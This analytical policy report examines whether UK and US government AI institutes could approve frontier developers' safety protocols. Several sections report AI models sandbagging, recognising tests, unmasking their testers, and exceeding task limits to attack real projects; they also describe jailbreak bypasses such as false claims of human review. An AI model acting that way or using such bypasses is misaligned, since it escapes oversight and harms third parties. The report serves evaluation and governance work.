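# Could government AI institutes approve frontier developers' safety protocols?

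## What it means for a government institute to approve a safety protocol

Frontier developers are the few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each writes its own safety protocol, a set of procedures for finding out whether a model could do serious harm and for preventing that harm. In most countries, no public body has to approve these protocols. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and a center in the US Commerce Department are government bodies that test frontier models. Whether either of them, or a new agency, could approve safety protocols depends largely on what approval means, and therefore on what the protocols contain.

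### Safety frameworks and safety cases

The main document in a protocol is the safety framework, in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards it applies when it finds them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, lists twelve developers that have published a framework. A current example is version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026.

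Google identifies ways a model could lead to severe harm, then works out the minimum abilities the model would need. It calls these Critical Capability Levels. Some concern misuse: helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, helping with cyberattacks, and manipulating people's beliefs on a large scale. Others concern AI research, and the highest of these describes a model that could do the work of any Google team trying to improve AI capabilities, at about the same cost. Before first releasing a new frontier model to outside users, Google runs "early warning evaluations" to see how close the model is to each level. An alert threshold is meant to signal that a model may reach a level before the next full assessment.

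When a model triggers the alert, staff assess how close it really is and draw up a response plan. The plan usually calls for tighter security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy) and safeguards on its use, such as safety training and monitoring. Staff then test the safeguards and estimate the remaining risk. The release goes ahead once "the appropriate governance function", a body inside Google, finds that risk acceptable.

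What counts as acceptable is a matter of judgment, and Google concedes that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". It weighs how well the safeguards work, how widely the model will be released and how often similar misuse has happened. It also treats the extra risk from its own release as probably low if a comparable model with weaker protections is already public. That is reasonable for a single firm, but it means one careless competitor can lower the standard for everybody, and an approver would have to decide whether to accept this argument. The government's role is small. If a model at a critical level poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, Google "aims" to share relevant information with the authorities.

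A framework covers a whole company. A safety case covers one system in one setting. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, define it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe in a particular use. It has four parts, which their own sketch of a case makes concrete:

- The objective is a level of risk. In the sketch, the yearly probability that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths must stay below one in ten million.
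- The argument is that the system could not cause such harm even if it tried, because it falls short of certain capability limits.
- The evidence includes test results, the methods behind them and reports from outside experts who attacked the system.
- The scope fixes the conditions under which all of this holds. The sketch allows for a year of improvements in how people use the model, after which the developer must write a new case.

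The reader of a safety case is supposed to presume that the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. Buhl and colleagues insist that the developer must show not only that it followed its framework but also why following it keeps the risk acceptable, for instance why a capability threshold sits where it does. This justification is probably the most useful thing a developer could give anyone asked to approve its protocol. Google's framework calls for a safety case once a model reaches a critical level.

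A safety case can also be hollow. The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, complain that AI researchers have adopted the term without much of the practice. Engineers in older industries start the case when they start the design and maintain it until they retire the system, whereas in AI it has mostly been an argument, made once the model is finished, that testers found nothing alarming. They point out that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because it failed to crash in tests. They also warn of "paper safety", where the case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the firm had already decided. Buhl and colleagues, who support safety cases, acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that they work, though most practitioners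 think they do.

Developers also change their frameworks often, without needing anyone's permission. Anthropic first issued its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to its public log (Anthropic, 2026), it rewrote the policy completely in February 2026 and issued three more versions by the end of May. Version 3.4 (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026) took effect on July 8. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework in the summer, after its Astra model came near the framework's critical threshold for cyberattack ability. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had met that threshold and needed stronger safeguards. There may be good reasons for all of these revisions, but a framework binds a developer only loosely if the developer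 can rewrite it as a model approaches its thresholds.

### Testing, auditing, approving, licensing and halting

People use "approval" for several things a public body might do about a frontier model. They call for different evidence and different powers.

| Act | What the public body judges | What follows if the answer is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | What a model can do, or how well its safeguards hold | The developer learns of the problem and decides what to do |
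| Compliance audit | Whether the developer did what its protocol or the law requires | The auditor reports a breach; any penalty depends on the law |
| Protocol approval | Whether the developer's protocol is good enough to operate under | The developer must revise it first |
| Release licensing | Whether one particular model may go out | The model stays unreleased |
| Halt order | Whether something already under way is too dangerous to continue | The developer must stop |

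Testing comes in two forms, capability evaluation and safeguard evaluation, and either can take place before a model's public release. AISI and the US center test models by agreement with developers.

An auditor checks whether a developer followed its safety protocol, but has no authority to decide what the protocol should require. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under its own policy, it found, among other lapses, that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. It explained that the delay had allowed better tests, and it lengthened the interval to six months. An outside auditor could have caught the missed deadline, but could not have decided whether the interval should be three months or six.

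Private review of this kind is growing. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes bringing in four outside organizations, including METR, to evaluate its models' alignment (whether they behave as intended), its safeguards and its monitoring. Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, the power to request outside review of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. These arrangements may well uncover serious problems, but they do not give a public body a veto.

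An institute that approves a protocol judges whether its thresholds are in the right place, whether its tests would detect a model crossing one, and whether the promised safeguards are strong enough. In principle, the institute could make this judgment without examining any particular model, and the approval would cover every model the developer builds under that protocol. The approval would lapse, at least in part, whenever the developer changed the text. At the pace Anthropic revised its protocol in 2026, it would have had to make five submissions in under five months.

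A release license covers a single model, so an authority could approve a developer's protocol and still refuse to license one of its models, for example because testers broke that model's safeguards in an afternoon. To issue a halt order, an authority needs evidence of danger and a legal power it can use quickly, but it doesn't need to have approved anything beforehand.

Existing law mostly does not require government approval of safety protocols. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that company frameworks became a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. OpenAI (2026) responded to the Californian and European rules with a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices align with them. Its Preparedness Framework remains the basis for how it manages the most serious risks.

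### Enforced self-regulation

In *Enforced Self-Regulation*, Braithwaite (1982) proposed controlling corporate crime by having regulators approve rules that companies write for themselves. Ayres and Braithwaite revised and expanded the argument in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Under this scheme, the government compels each firm to write rules suited to its own circumstances. Outsiders may comment on the rules before a regulator approves them or sends them back for being too lax. The firm sets up its own inspectors, and the government's inspectors mainly check that those people are independent and tough. Breaking the approved rules is punishable by law.

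Braithwaite's case for this is based on what firms know and what governments can afford. In 1968 the American association of securities dealers inspected 45% of its members. The following year, government inspectors inspected 5.5% of the dealers who were not members. At one drug company's Australian plant, a team of company inspectors, usually three, made two unannounced visits a year, each lasting more than a week. The health department sent one person for one day a year, and the plant's staff knew the date in advance.

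For Braithwaite, the basic weakness of voluntary schemes is that firms more capable of regulating themselves "are not necessarily more willing" to do it. A company will stop violations that cost it money, and some that cost it nothing, but will commonly ignore advice that goes much further. So he adds compulsion. A firm's compliance director must tell the regulator when management overrules the director, and failing to do so is a crime. The regulator may not approve rules that fall below minimum standards set by the legislature.

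This approach is appealing for frontier AI because developers know far more about their models than any ministry does, and detailed rules written into law would soon go out of date. Buhl and colleagues defend safety cases on similar grounds, arguing that developers can choose the methods that suit a particular system and regulators can draw on the developers' expertise.

The comparison is weaker in one important respect, because governments counted mining deaths but nobody has a comparable record for the catastrophes that AI frameworks are meant to prevent. Governments knew that American coal miners were three times as likely as British ones to die at work, so Braithwaite could suggest that a legislature tell a mine regulator to approve rules only if they would halve deaths and injuries by a certain year. An approver of AI rules would have to rely on arguments and test results, much of which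 would come from the firm seeking approval.

Delay is a problem too. Braithwaite cites figures showing that American nuclear construction permits in 1973 took six months on average when only the applicant took part, and 29 months when an outside party had full standing to intervene. Developers would release several generations of AI models during a 29-month review.

### What an approver needs

Enforced self-regulation works only if the regulator can tell a strict rule from a lax one and can enforce its decision to approve or reject a rule. For AI safety protocols, these conditions imply five requirements.

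1. A standard to judge by. The approver needs some statement, ideally in law, of how much risk is too much or what a protocol must achieve. Without one, a refusal is just the reviewer's opinion, and the developer cannot know what to fix.
2. Expertise. The reviewers must be able to find the weak step in an argument written by people who know the system better than they do. Buhl and colleagues count the capacity to review safety cases among the problems still to solve, for developers as well as regulators.
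3. Access to models and internal evidence. Running tests on a finished model is not enough if what matters is how the developer trained it, which warnings its staff raised and what happened in earlier incidents. One drug company executive told Braithwaite that the firm's officers had instructions to answer only the questions government inspectors asked and to volunteer nothing.
4. Legal power. The approver must be able to demand a protocol, reject it and see that breaches bring a penalty. A body that can do none of these things gives advice.
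5. Independence from developers and from politicians. A reviewer who needs a company's goodwill has a reason to be gentle with it. A reviewer who answers to a minister or a president may have to favor one company, or punish another, for reasons that have nothing to do with safety.

These requirements can conflict. An institute without legal power gets its access by staying on good terms with developers, which makes it harder to remain independent of them. Recruiting experts from the leading companies gives an institute more knowledge but creates a similar problem.

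### Institutes founded for research

The British government announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the month it hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The institute's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave its mission as "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The institute was to evaluate advanced systems, carry out safety research and help governments, companies and academics exchange information voluntarily. Ministers had good reason to want such a body, because most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies that built them, and no outsider could verify the results. Some tests also needed secret national security knowledge that only a government has.

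In the same document, the UK government ruled out almost everything that approval would involve. It wrote that the institute "is not a regulator", would not set out to designate any system as safe, and would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions". Part of the reason was scientific, since evaluations might be unable to establish the limits of what a model can do or to give assurance that safeguards work. This concern applies at least as strongly to approving a protocol that relies on tests.

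In February 2025 the institute became the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said in a written statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), that it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would gain a criminal misuse team working with the Home Office. Kyle said the staff had always focused on these risks and that their work did not center on deciding what counts as bias or discrimination. But the 2023 document had listed biased outputs and discrimination among the institute's early evaluation priorities, so the remit did narrow. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, welcomed the possible scrutiny of military AI but warned that superficial checks in the name of security could clear systems before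 they were ready. She argued that evaluation had to be "insulated from industry partnerships".

The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute at the time of the Bletchley summit and placed it in the Commerce Department's standards agency. In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A year later the center still had no law establishing it. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) described a bill, then just out of committee, that would have done so. By late October 2026, the center's acronym had become CAISSI, as in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) gives the full name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and says its staff were reporting informally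 to the White House.

The UK's AI Security Institute has grown a great deal but is still the same kind of organization. On its website, it describes itself as a research organization within the UK's technology department, with more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and access to leading models before their release. It says its close work with companies lets it "support their safety-related decisions".

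## The UK AI Security Institute: measuring capabilities and judging safeguards

If any existing government body has the expertise to judge a developer's safety protocol, it is probably the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that AISI had almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff of CAISI, its US counterpart. It also has priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing resources. Its parent department, DSIT, has set aside £240 million for it from 2026–27 to 2029–30, an average of £60 million a year.

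Developers give AISI early access to their models voluntarily. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release and attracting top technical staff despite paying less than industry. It also points out that AISI cannot compel a company to share a model and lost early access for 17 days in the autumn of 2026 after the White House intervened.

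AISI tested more than 30 frontier models between November 2023 and late 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. Before that report, it had shared its results mainly with government and AI companies, as its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* acknowledges. Outsiders therefore had little to judge the institute by. AISI published far more in 2026, including results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and several OpenAI models.

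### How AISI measures a capability

To design a capability evaluation, testers start with a type of harm, identify the skills someone would need to cause it, and write tasks that require those skills. The simplest tasks are questions that software can mark. Harder ones require the model to write a complete laboratory procedure, or to carry out a long series of steps by itself in a simulated computer network. AISI also studies people using the models. In one study, non-experts with access to frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible procedure for a piece of virology work, compared with people who had only the internet.

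AISI compares models' scores with those of human experts who answer the same questions. Experts with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% on its biology questions and 48% on its chemistry questions. The best models now exceed this baseline by up to 60%.

Testers also have to draw out a model's full capabilities, a step they call elicitation. A model does better with good instructions and with a scaffold, the software around it that lets it use tools and plan. AISI's staff spent two weeks improving one scaffold and raised a leading model's score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. In the summer of 2026, AISI reported that letting a model use more computing power on a task also changes the capability that testers measure, and even how fast frontier models seem to improve. A tester who makes little effort will therefore underestimate how dangerous a model is. An approver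 would have to ask how hard a developer tried before accepting its finding that a model cannot do something.

AISI normally runs each task 10 times and averages the results. Other AI models do some of the marking, and AISI has checked some of the model-written procedures in a laboratory. Someone also has to examine how the model got its answers, because a high score doesn't always mean that it solved the intended problem. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

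The most recent example is a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the network had been through a security review and that the testers planted no way in, so the model had to find its own. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), the earlier GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs before a technical fault stopped the twelfth, and the still earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI ran all three with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results show what the models can do, which may be much more than a member of the public could get them to do.

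This work matters for safety protocols because a framework's safeguards take effect only when a model crosses a capability threshold. AISI already assesses models against developers' own thresholds, so it would have a fair chance of noticing if a developer's tests missed that a model had crossed one. But testing a model cannot show whether the developer set the threshold in the right place.

### How AISI judges safeguards

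AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025, recommends that developers evaluate their protections against misuse in five steps:

1. State the requirements. The developer says what its safeguards must achieve, against which kinds of attacker and on what assumptions.
2. List the safeguards. Some stop a user from getting harmful help out of the system, some keep dangerous people away from it altogether, and some keep the other safeguards working over time.
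3. Gather evidence. This can include attacks by hired experts, standard sets of harmful requests and automated attacks. Outsiders should collect some of the evidence or check it.
4. Plan to reassess, because people keep finding new attacks.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write down why. AISI sees value in showing this justification to outsiders for criticism.

The developer makes the decision in step 5. An approver would make that decision instead, and would also need a say in step 1, since a developer that sets itself a weak requirement will easily meet it. AISI suggests deriving requirements from the developer's existing policies. For example, a rule that users may not use the model for cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent them from doing so.

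No system AISI had tested by the end of 2025 would have met such an absolute requirement, because its staff found a universal jailbreak in every one. A universal jailbreak is a method of attack that gets a model to answer a wide range of requests it should refuse. A realistic requirement has to specify how resistant a system must be, and the obvious measure is how much work an attacker must do.

By that measure, some safeguards have improved a great deal. AISI tested how well two leading systems, released six months apart, resisted requests for help with biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the first system's safeguards and more than seven hours to defeat the second's, about 40 times as long. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer. But biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended areas. Safeguards against other kinds of misuse were often much easier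 to defeat, even on the same model, and some very recent systems failed against basic, widely known methods. Safeguards also do not improve automatically as models become more capable. Across the models in a public attack competition, general ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well they resisted.

This unevenness makes it hard to approve protocols from their text alone. Two developers could promise the same layers of protection, yet one system might resist attacks for hours while the other failed within minutes. AISI found that the difference depends mostly on how much effort the company put in. An approver would probably want test results from real systems built under the protocol before accepting it.

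### What developers credit to the two institutes

Developers usually release a model with a system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards. These cards offer some evidence of whether outside testing finds problems. In July 2026, Transformer noted that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for its Mythos and Fable models each listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had found and none that the US center had found. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one section on AISI's alignment tests and another on its tests of monitorability, meaning how well an overseer can catch the model misbehaving.

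The two institutes once worked more as equals. In late 2024 they jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In September 2025 AISI described its voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI on model security, and that November it published alignment tests of three Claude models, one of which was not yet released. The institutes still cooperate. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

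A system card contains only what the developer chose to publish, so both the US center and AISI may have found more than the cards include. AISI's findings were good enough for companies to acknowledge them publicly, but the cards don't show how a company would have reacted to a finding that threatened its release date.

Outside testers other than government institutes can also get results. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity organization SecureBio, gives the dates of one such assessment. SecureBio got access to the model on October 26. It found that an early version with one layer of protection switched off rarely refused a certain kind of dangerous request, although versions with full safeguards always refused. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every time. SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13, and the model was released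 four days later. The test took 18 days and clearly improved the product, though OpenAI was free to ignore the findings.

### How a reviewer would examine a safety case

A safety case should bring results like these together in a single argument. AISI has published on safety cases since August 2024, mostly templates and worked examples. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) covers the simplest kind of argument, that the model lacks the ability to cause the harm, which Buhl and colleagues also used in their sketch. The template is meant to inform decisions about releasing a model, and the paper presents it as a proof of concept with significant uncertainty about the specifics.

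Suppose a developer submits such a case for cyberattacks. A reviewer would work through it in four stages.

The claim might be that releasing the model will not let unskilled people break into well-defended company networks. The reviewer first checks whether this is the right claim. For instance, it leaves out skilled attackers and poorly defended networks, which are probably more common.

The developer then argues that a successful attack needs certain skills, that its test tasks require those skills, and that a model which fails the tasks therefore cannot carry out the attack. Each of these claims can be wrong. The tasks may leave out an easier route to the attack, or the model may fail alone but succeed with a little human help.

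The evidence is the test results, so the reviewer wants to know how many runs the developer made, how much computing power it allowed and how good the scaffold was.

In the last stage, the reviewer looks for a rebuttal, a reason the claim could be false even though the evidence is accurate. This stage takes the most expertise, and AISI's own testing would help most here. Its staff know how much a better scaffold can raise a score because they have raised scores this way themselves. They could also run the model on a harder test. A developer that argued in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra could not break into a company network would have had to withdraw the argument on December 1.

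At that point the developer needs a different kind of argument, and the template names two. In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model has the ability and relies on safeguards to stop anyone from using that ability. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, from May 2025, gives an example of a case based on safeguards against misuse. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer accepts that the model could cause the harm even with the safeguards in place, and relies on it to behave well. As models become more capable, developers will have to rely more on these two arguments, for which the evidence is weaker.

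### What 300 clean trials prove

A control argument might be supported by a test in which people made 300 attempts to get harmful help from a system and the safeguards stopped every one. If those attempts were representative of what real attackers would try, how often might the safeguards still fail?

If the safeguards fail on a fraction *p* of attempts, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent trials is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. So after 300 trials without a failure, the testers can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of failure-free trials gives the same figure. If users make 100,000 such attempts, up to 1,000 could succeed. To lower that upper bound to 10, the testers would need 30,000 trials without a failure.

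It takes far less testing to show that a model is dangerous than to show that it is safe. Twelve successes in 12 runs are enough for 95% confidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can break into a network like Zero Energy at least 78% of the time. An approver can therefore have a solid reason to refuse after a few runs, but approval may require more testing than anyone can carry out. Buhl and colleagues sketched a safety case in which the yearly risk was below one in ten million, and no realistic number of trials could establish that directly.

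Whether 1,000 successes in 100,000 attempts is acceptable depends on what each success gives the attacker. A rude poem would matter little, but even one success may be too many if it supplies a missing step in making a weapon. It also matters whether an attacker needs several successes in a row, and whether the developer would notice and ban someone who kept trying. AISI's experts can estimate all of this, but their estimates can't settle how much risk the public should bear. An approver would need the law to set that standard, and it currently does not.

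The word "representative" also involves a large assumption, because real attackers look for weak spots rather than picking their attempts at random. Once one attacker finds a weak spot and tells the others, the old failure rate no longer applies. In a note added to the GPT-6 Astra card six days after publication, OpenAI warned that a lack of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

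### What outside testers cannot see

AISI normally tests a model through an interface, sending requests and reading the responses. AISI says it often cannot fine-tune the model (train it further to bring out hidden abilities), so it may underestimate what the model can do. It also says the version it tests may have different safeguards from the public version. *Secure third party access to frontier AI* (2026), from the British defense think tank RUSI, explains why this difference matters. A model is the trained neural network, while a system also includes the network's filters, its interface and the setting in which people use it. One model can therefore be part of many systems with very different risks.

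A safety protocol also covers things that can't be tested through the model's interface, including security and training. Thieves who copy the model's weights can run it without the developer's filters, yet AISI's five steps for evaluating safeguards explicitly exclude protection against theft. During training, staff may see warning signs that don't appear in the finished model.

Developers can also start using models internally well before release, for purposes that customers never see. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) says Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Models that do so much of a developer's research could undermine its safety work even if they are never released, and a reviewer who looks only at release candidates would miss this risk.

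AISI has begun to test the safeguards that frontier companies use internally. In July 2026, it published early lessons from attacking the monitors these companies use to watch their own models. It also says it has privileged access to the companies' development approaches. An approver would need this kind of evidence, but AISI gets it by invitation, and each company decides what to show.

### Models that recognize tests

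A trustworthiness argument depends on watching how a model behaves when it could do harm. In one AISI test of this kind, the model acts as an assistant to AI researchers and gets opportunities to sabotage their safety work. A second model simulates the researchers and the responses of the computer tools. The testers record whether the model takes the opportunities and how often it identifies the situation as a test.

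Tests of behavior can produce alarming results. In September 2026, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra often attacked simulated software projects without permission, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). AISI published this finding 25 days after OpenAI issued the model's system card. An approver that had accepted OpenAI's protocol based on the card would have needed the power to reopen its decision.

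Reassuring results are harder to interpret, because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave well only for that reason. A model might also sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. For the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts of past tests and found no model reasoning about doing badly on purpose. In a few transcripts, the model noticed it was being tested and acted differently.

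Newer models seem to notice much more often that they are being tested. Faisal reports that in AISI's evaluation of GPT-6.2 Astra, the model suspected this in 85% of runs. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a similar finding from OpenAI's system card. The 85% figure is very high, but AISI's earlier figure came from different tests, so the two do not measure a trend.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested also reduces how much the trials reveal about its behavior in real use. Suppose a model never misbehaves in 300 trials but suspects a test in 85% of them. Only the other 45 trials show how it acts when it believes the situation is real. At 95% confidence, 45 clean trials are consistent with a failure rate as high as 6% to 7%, compared with 1% for 300 trials. The upper limit could be higher still, because a model may suspect a test without mentioning it.

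Testers can try to make their tests more realistic, but this is difficult. In April 2026, AISI put an AI agent in a sealed-off environment on the institute's research platform and tried to hide where it was running. The agent identified the institute by name, worked out who one of its human operators was and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research. Testers can also look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, and AISI has trained small classifiers, known as probes, to do this. The probes worked well on small models, but less well on a larger one doing a more complicated task. Probes also require access to the model's internals, which an ordinary interface does not provide.

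### Whether a government institute can keep pace

AISI's experience gives some support to the common objection that a government approver could not keep up with AI. In late 2025, models usually managed only the easiest of the first three stages of one of its simulated networks. A year later, GPT-6.2 Astra completed a harder network in five hours (Shanklin, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*). AISI had expected that test to last "for a lot longer". The *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete alone was doubling about every eight months. By May 2026, AISI had found that the doubling had sped up and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends.

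Testing such models has also become dangerous. In August 2026, AISI disclosed that AI agents had gone beyond the limits of their task during a cyber evaluation and acted against real people and organizations. It found 19 cases in 10 of 122 runs, including one in which an agent proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project. OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the unsanctioned actions, notes that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could use the internet. AISI considers this a possible contributing cause. To their credit, AISI's staff shut everything down within an hour of the alert and published a full account.

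But AISI also paused its highest-risk cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that the institute could resume most evaluation only at the end of September, after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring. GPT-6 Astra's system card appeared during that pause. A research institute can pause for several weeks, but an approver whose tests were a condition of release would have had to hold up every developer in the meantime or let models through untested.

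Even so, governments can keep up in some respects. AISI built a test hard enough to separate GPT-5.6 Sol from its successors, and it published results for GPT-6.2 Astra two weeks after the model's release. Few organizations outside the leading developers could have done this. AISI also tracks how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind the frontier in cyber ability. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025 and had narrowed to four to seven months by summer 2026. An approver could use these figures to estimate how long a refusal could keep a dangerous ability out of general circulation.

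AISI's main difficulty is that measuring a risk quickly does not show how to control it. AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (November 29, 2026) that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes the letter as saying that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems.

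An institute that believes this could still give a protocol temporary approval for the models of the next few months, but it could not honestly approve a protocol that relies on the same techniques for much stronger models. In October 2026, AISI set out the technical practices it thinks developers most urgently need and said it would work with industry to develop them. For now, adopting these practices is voluntary.

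## The US center: testing by agreement, without legal power

The US center does much the same kind of testing as AISI, with far less money and no more legal power. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops ways to measure things and helps industry agree on technical standards. NIST does not regulate, so it can't stop a company from selling a product that does badly in tests.

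### What the law lets the center do

An American agency can impose duties on companies only if Congress has given it the power. NIST's *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions*, last updated in March 2026, lists two statutes behind the agency's AI work. In 2020, Congress told NIST to develop a framework for managing AI risks and to support technical standards. In 2022, it added research, testing and testbeds. Neither entry mentions the center or any authority over developers. NIST's older powers are similarly weak. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)* lists a power to request that manufacturers take part in voluntary standards for weights, measures and quantities.

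The center grew out of President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump rescinded on January 20, 2025. Its role is now based on instructions from the commerce secretary and on the AI Action Plan, a list of policies the White House published in July 2025. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that supports the center, notes that the plan uses "should" rather than "shall" when describing what agencies are to do. A later secretary or president could change this without Congress's approval, unless Congress passes a bill like the one Roll Call described.

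NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the center's current tasks. ("Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).) The center helps to write guidelines and voluntary standards, makes voluntary agreements with developers, and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. It also examines foreign models for hidden backdoors. None of its tasks involves approving a protocol, licensing a release or punishing a developer. The center is also supposed to protect American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which would be an odd task for a regulator.

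The Commerce Department does have coercive powers, and in June 2026 the government used export controls to suspend access to Anthropic's Fable 5. But a different bureau of the department handles them, not the center.

### The testing agreements

The center gets access to unreleased models by agreement with the companies that develop them. OpenAI and Anthropic were the first to agree, in August 2024. Each signed a memorandum of understanding that sets out how the center will get access to its major new models before and after their release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The center and the companies would also research how to evaluate and reduce risks together, and the center planned to work with the British institute to suggest safety improvements. Jackson (2024) points out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety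 Institute* that such memoranda are not legally binding.

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed with their own agreements in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that developers frequently supply versions of a model with safeguards reduced or removed. Experts from other agencies can take part in the testing, and some of the work can happen in classified settings. The center had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the Action Plan. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, a spokesperson confirmed that the arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI continue under "updated MOUs".

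SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) concluded that every major American frontier lab was taking part in the testing, although NIST's announcement did not mention Meta. According to the same article, the center's work with Anthropic showed that a user could bypass a model's protections by claiming that a human had already reviewed the request, or by substituting characters in the text. Anthropic then fixed both weaknesses.

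The public knows the terms of these agreements mainly from NIST's press releases, which do not specify how early a developer must hand over a model, how long the testers get, which models count as "major" or what the center may publish. They also do not explain what changed in the renegotiation. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests. Transformer reported that in May the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the three newer agreements without explanation.

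The most important unanswered question for protocol approval is whether the center may see anything besides the models, such as a developer's plans and internal records.

The center could not legally stop a developer from withdrawing. *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, says labs "can walk away at any time" (Sexton, 2026). If one did, the center would lose early access to its models and, probably more important, access to the versions without safeguards. The center could still test whatever the developer released to the public, as it already does with Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. But testers can modify an open-weight model as they like, whereas a closed American model would have all its filters in place. They would learn much less about what it could do.

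Developers do have reasons to stay. SecureWorld argues that participating companies help define what the government regards as safe AI and look responsible to customers. The government is also a customer, and the center has agreed with the General Services Administration, which runs much of federal purchasing, to support the evaluation of AI systems that agencies buy. A company that left would also annoy an administration that has already used export controls against one model. These reasons encourage companies to stay on good terms with the government, but don't oblige them to act on what the testers find.

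### Executive Order 14409

In early May 2026, according to Axios, the Trump administration was considering some form of preclearance for new models. But the order the president signed on June 2, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), kept everything voluntary for developers.

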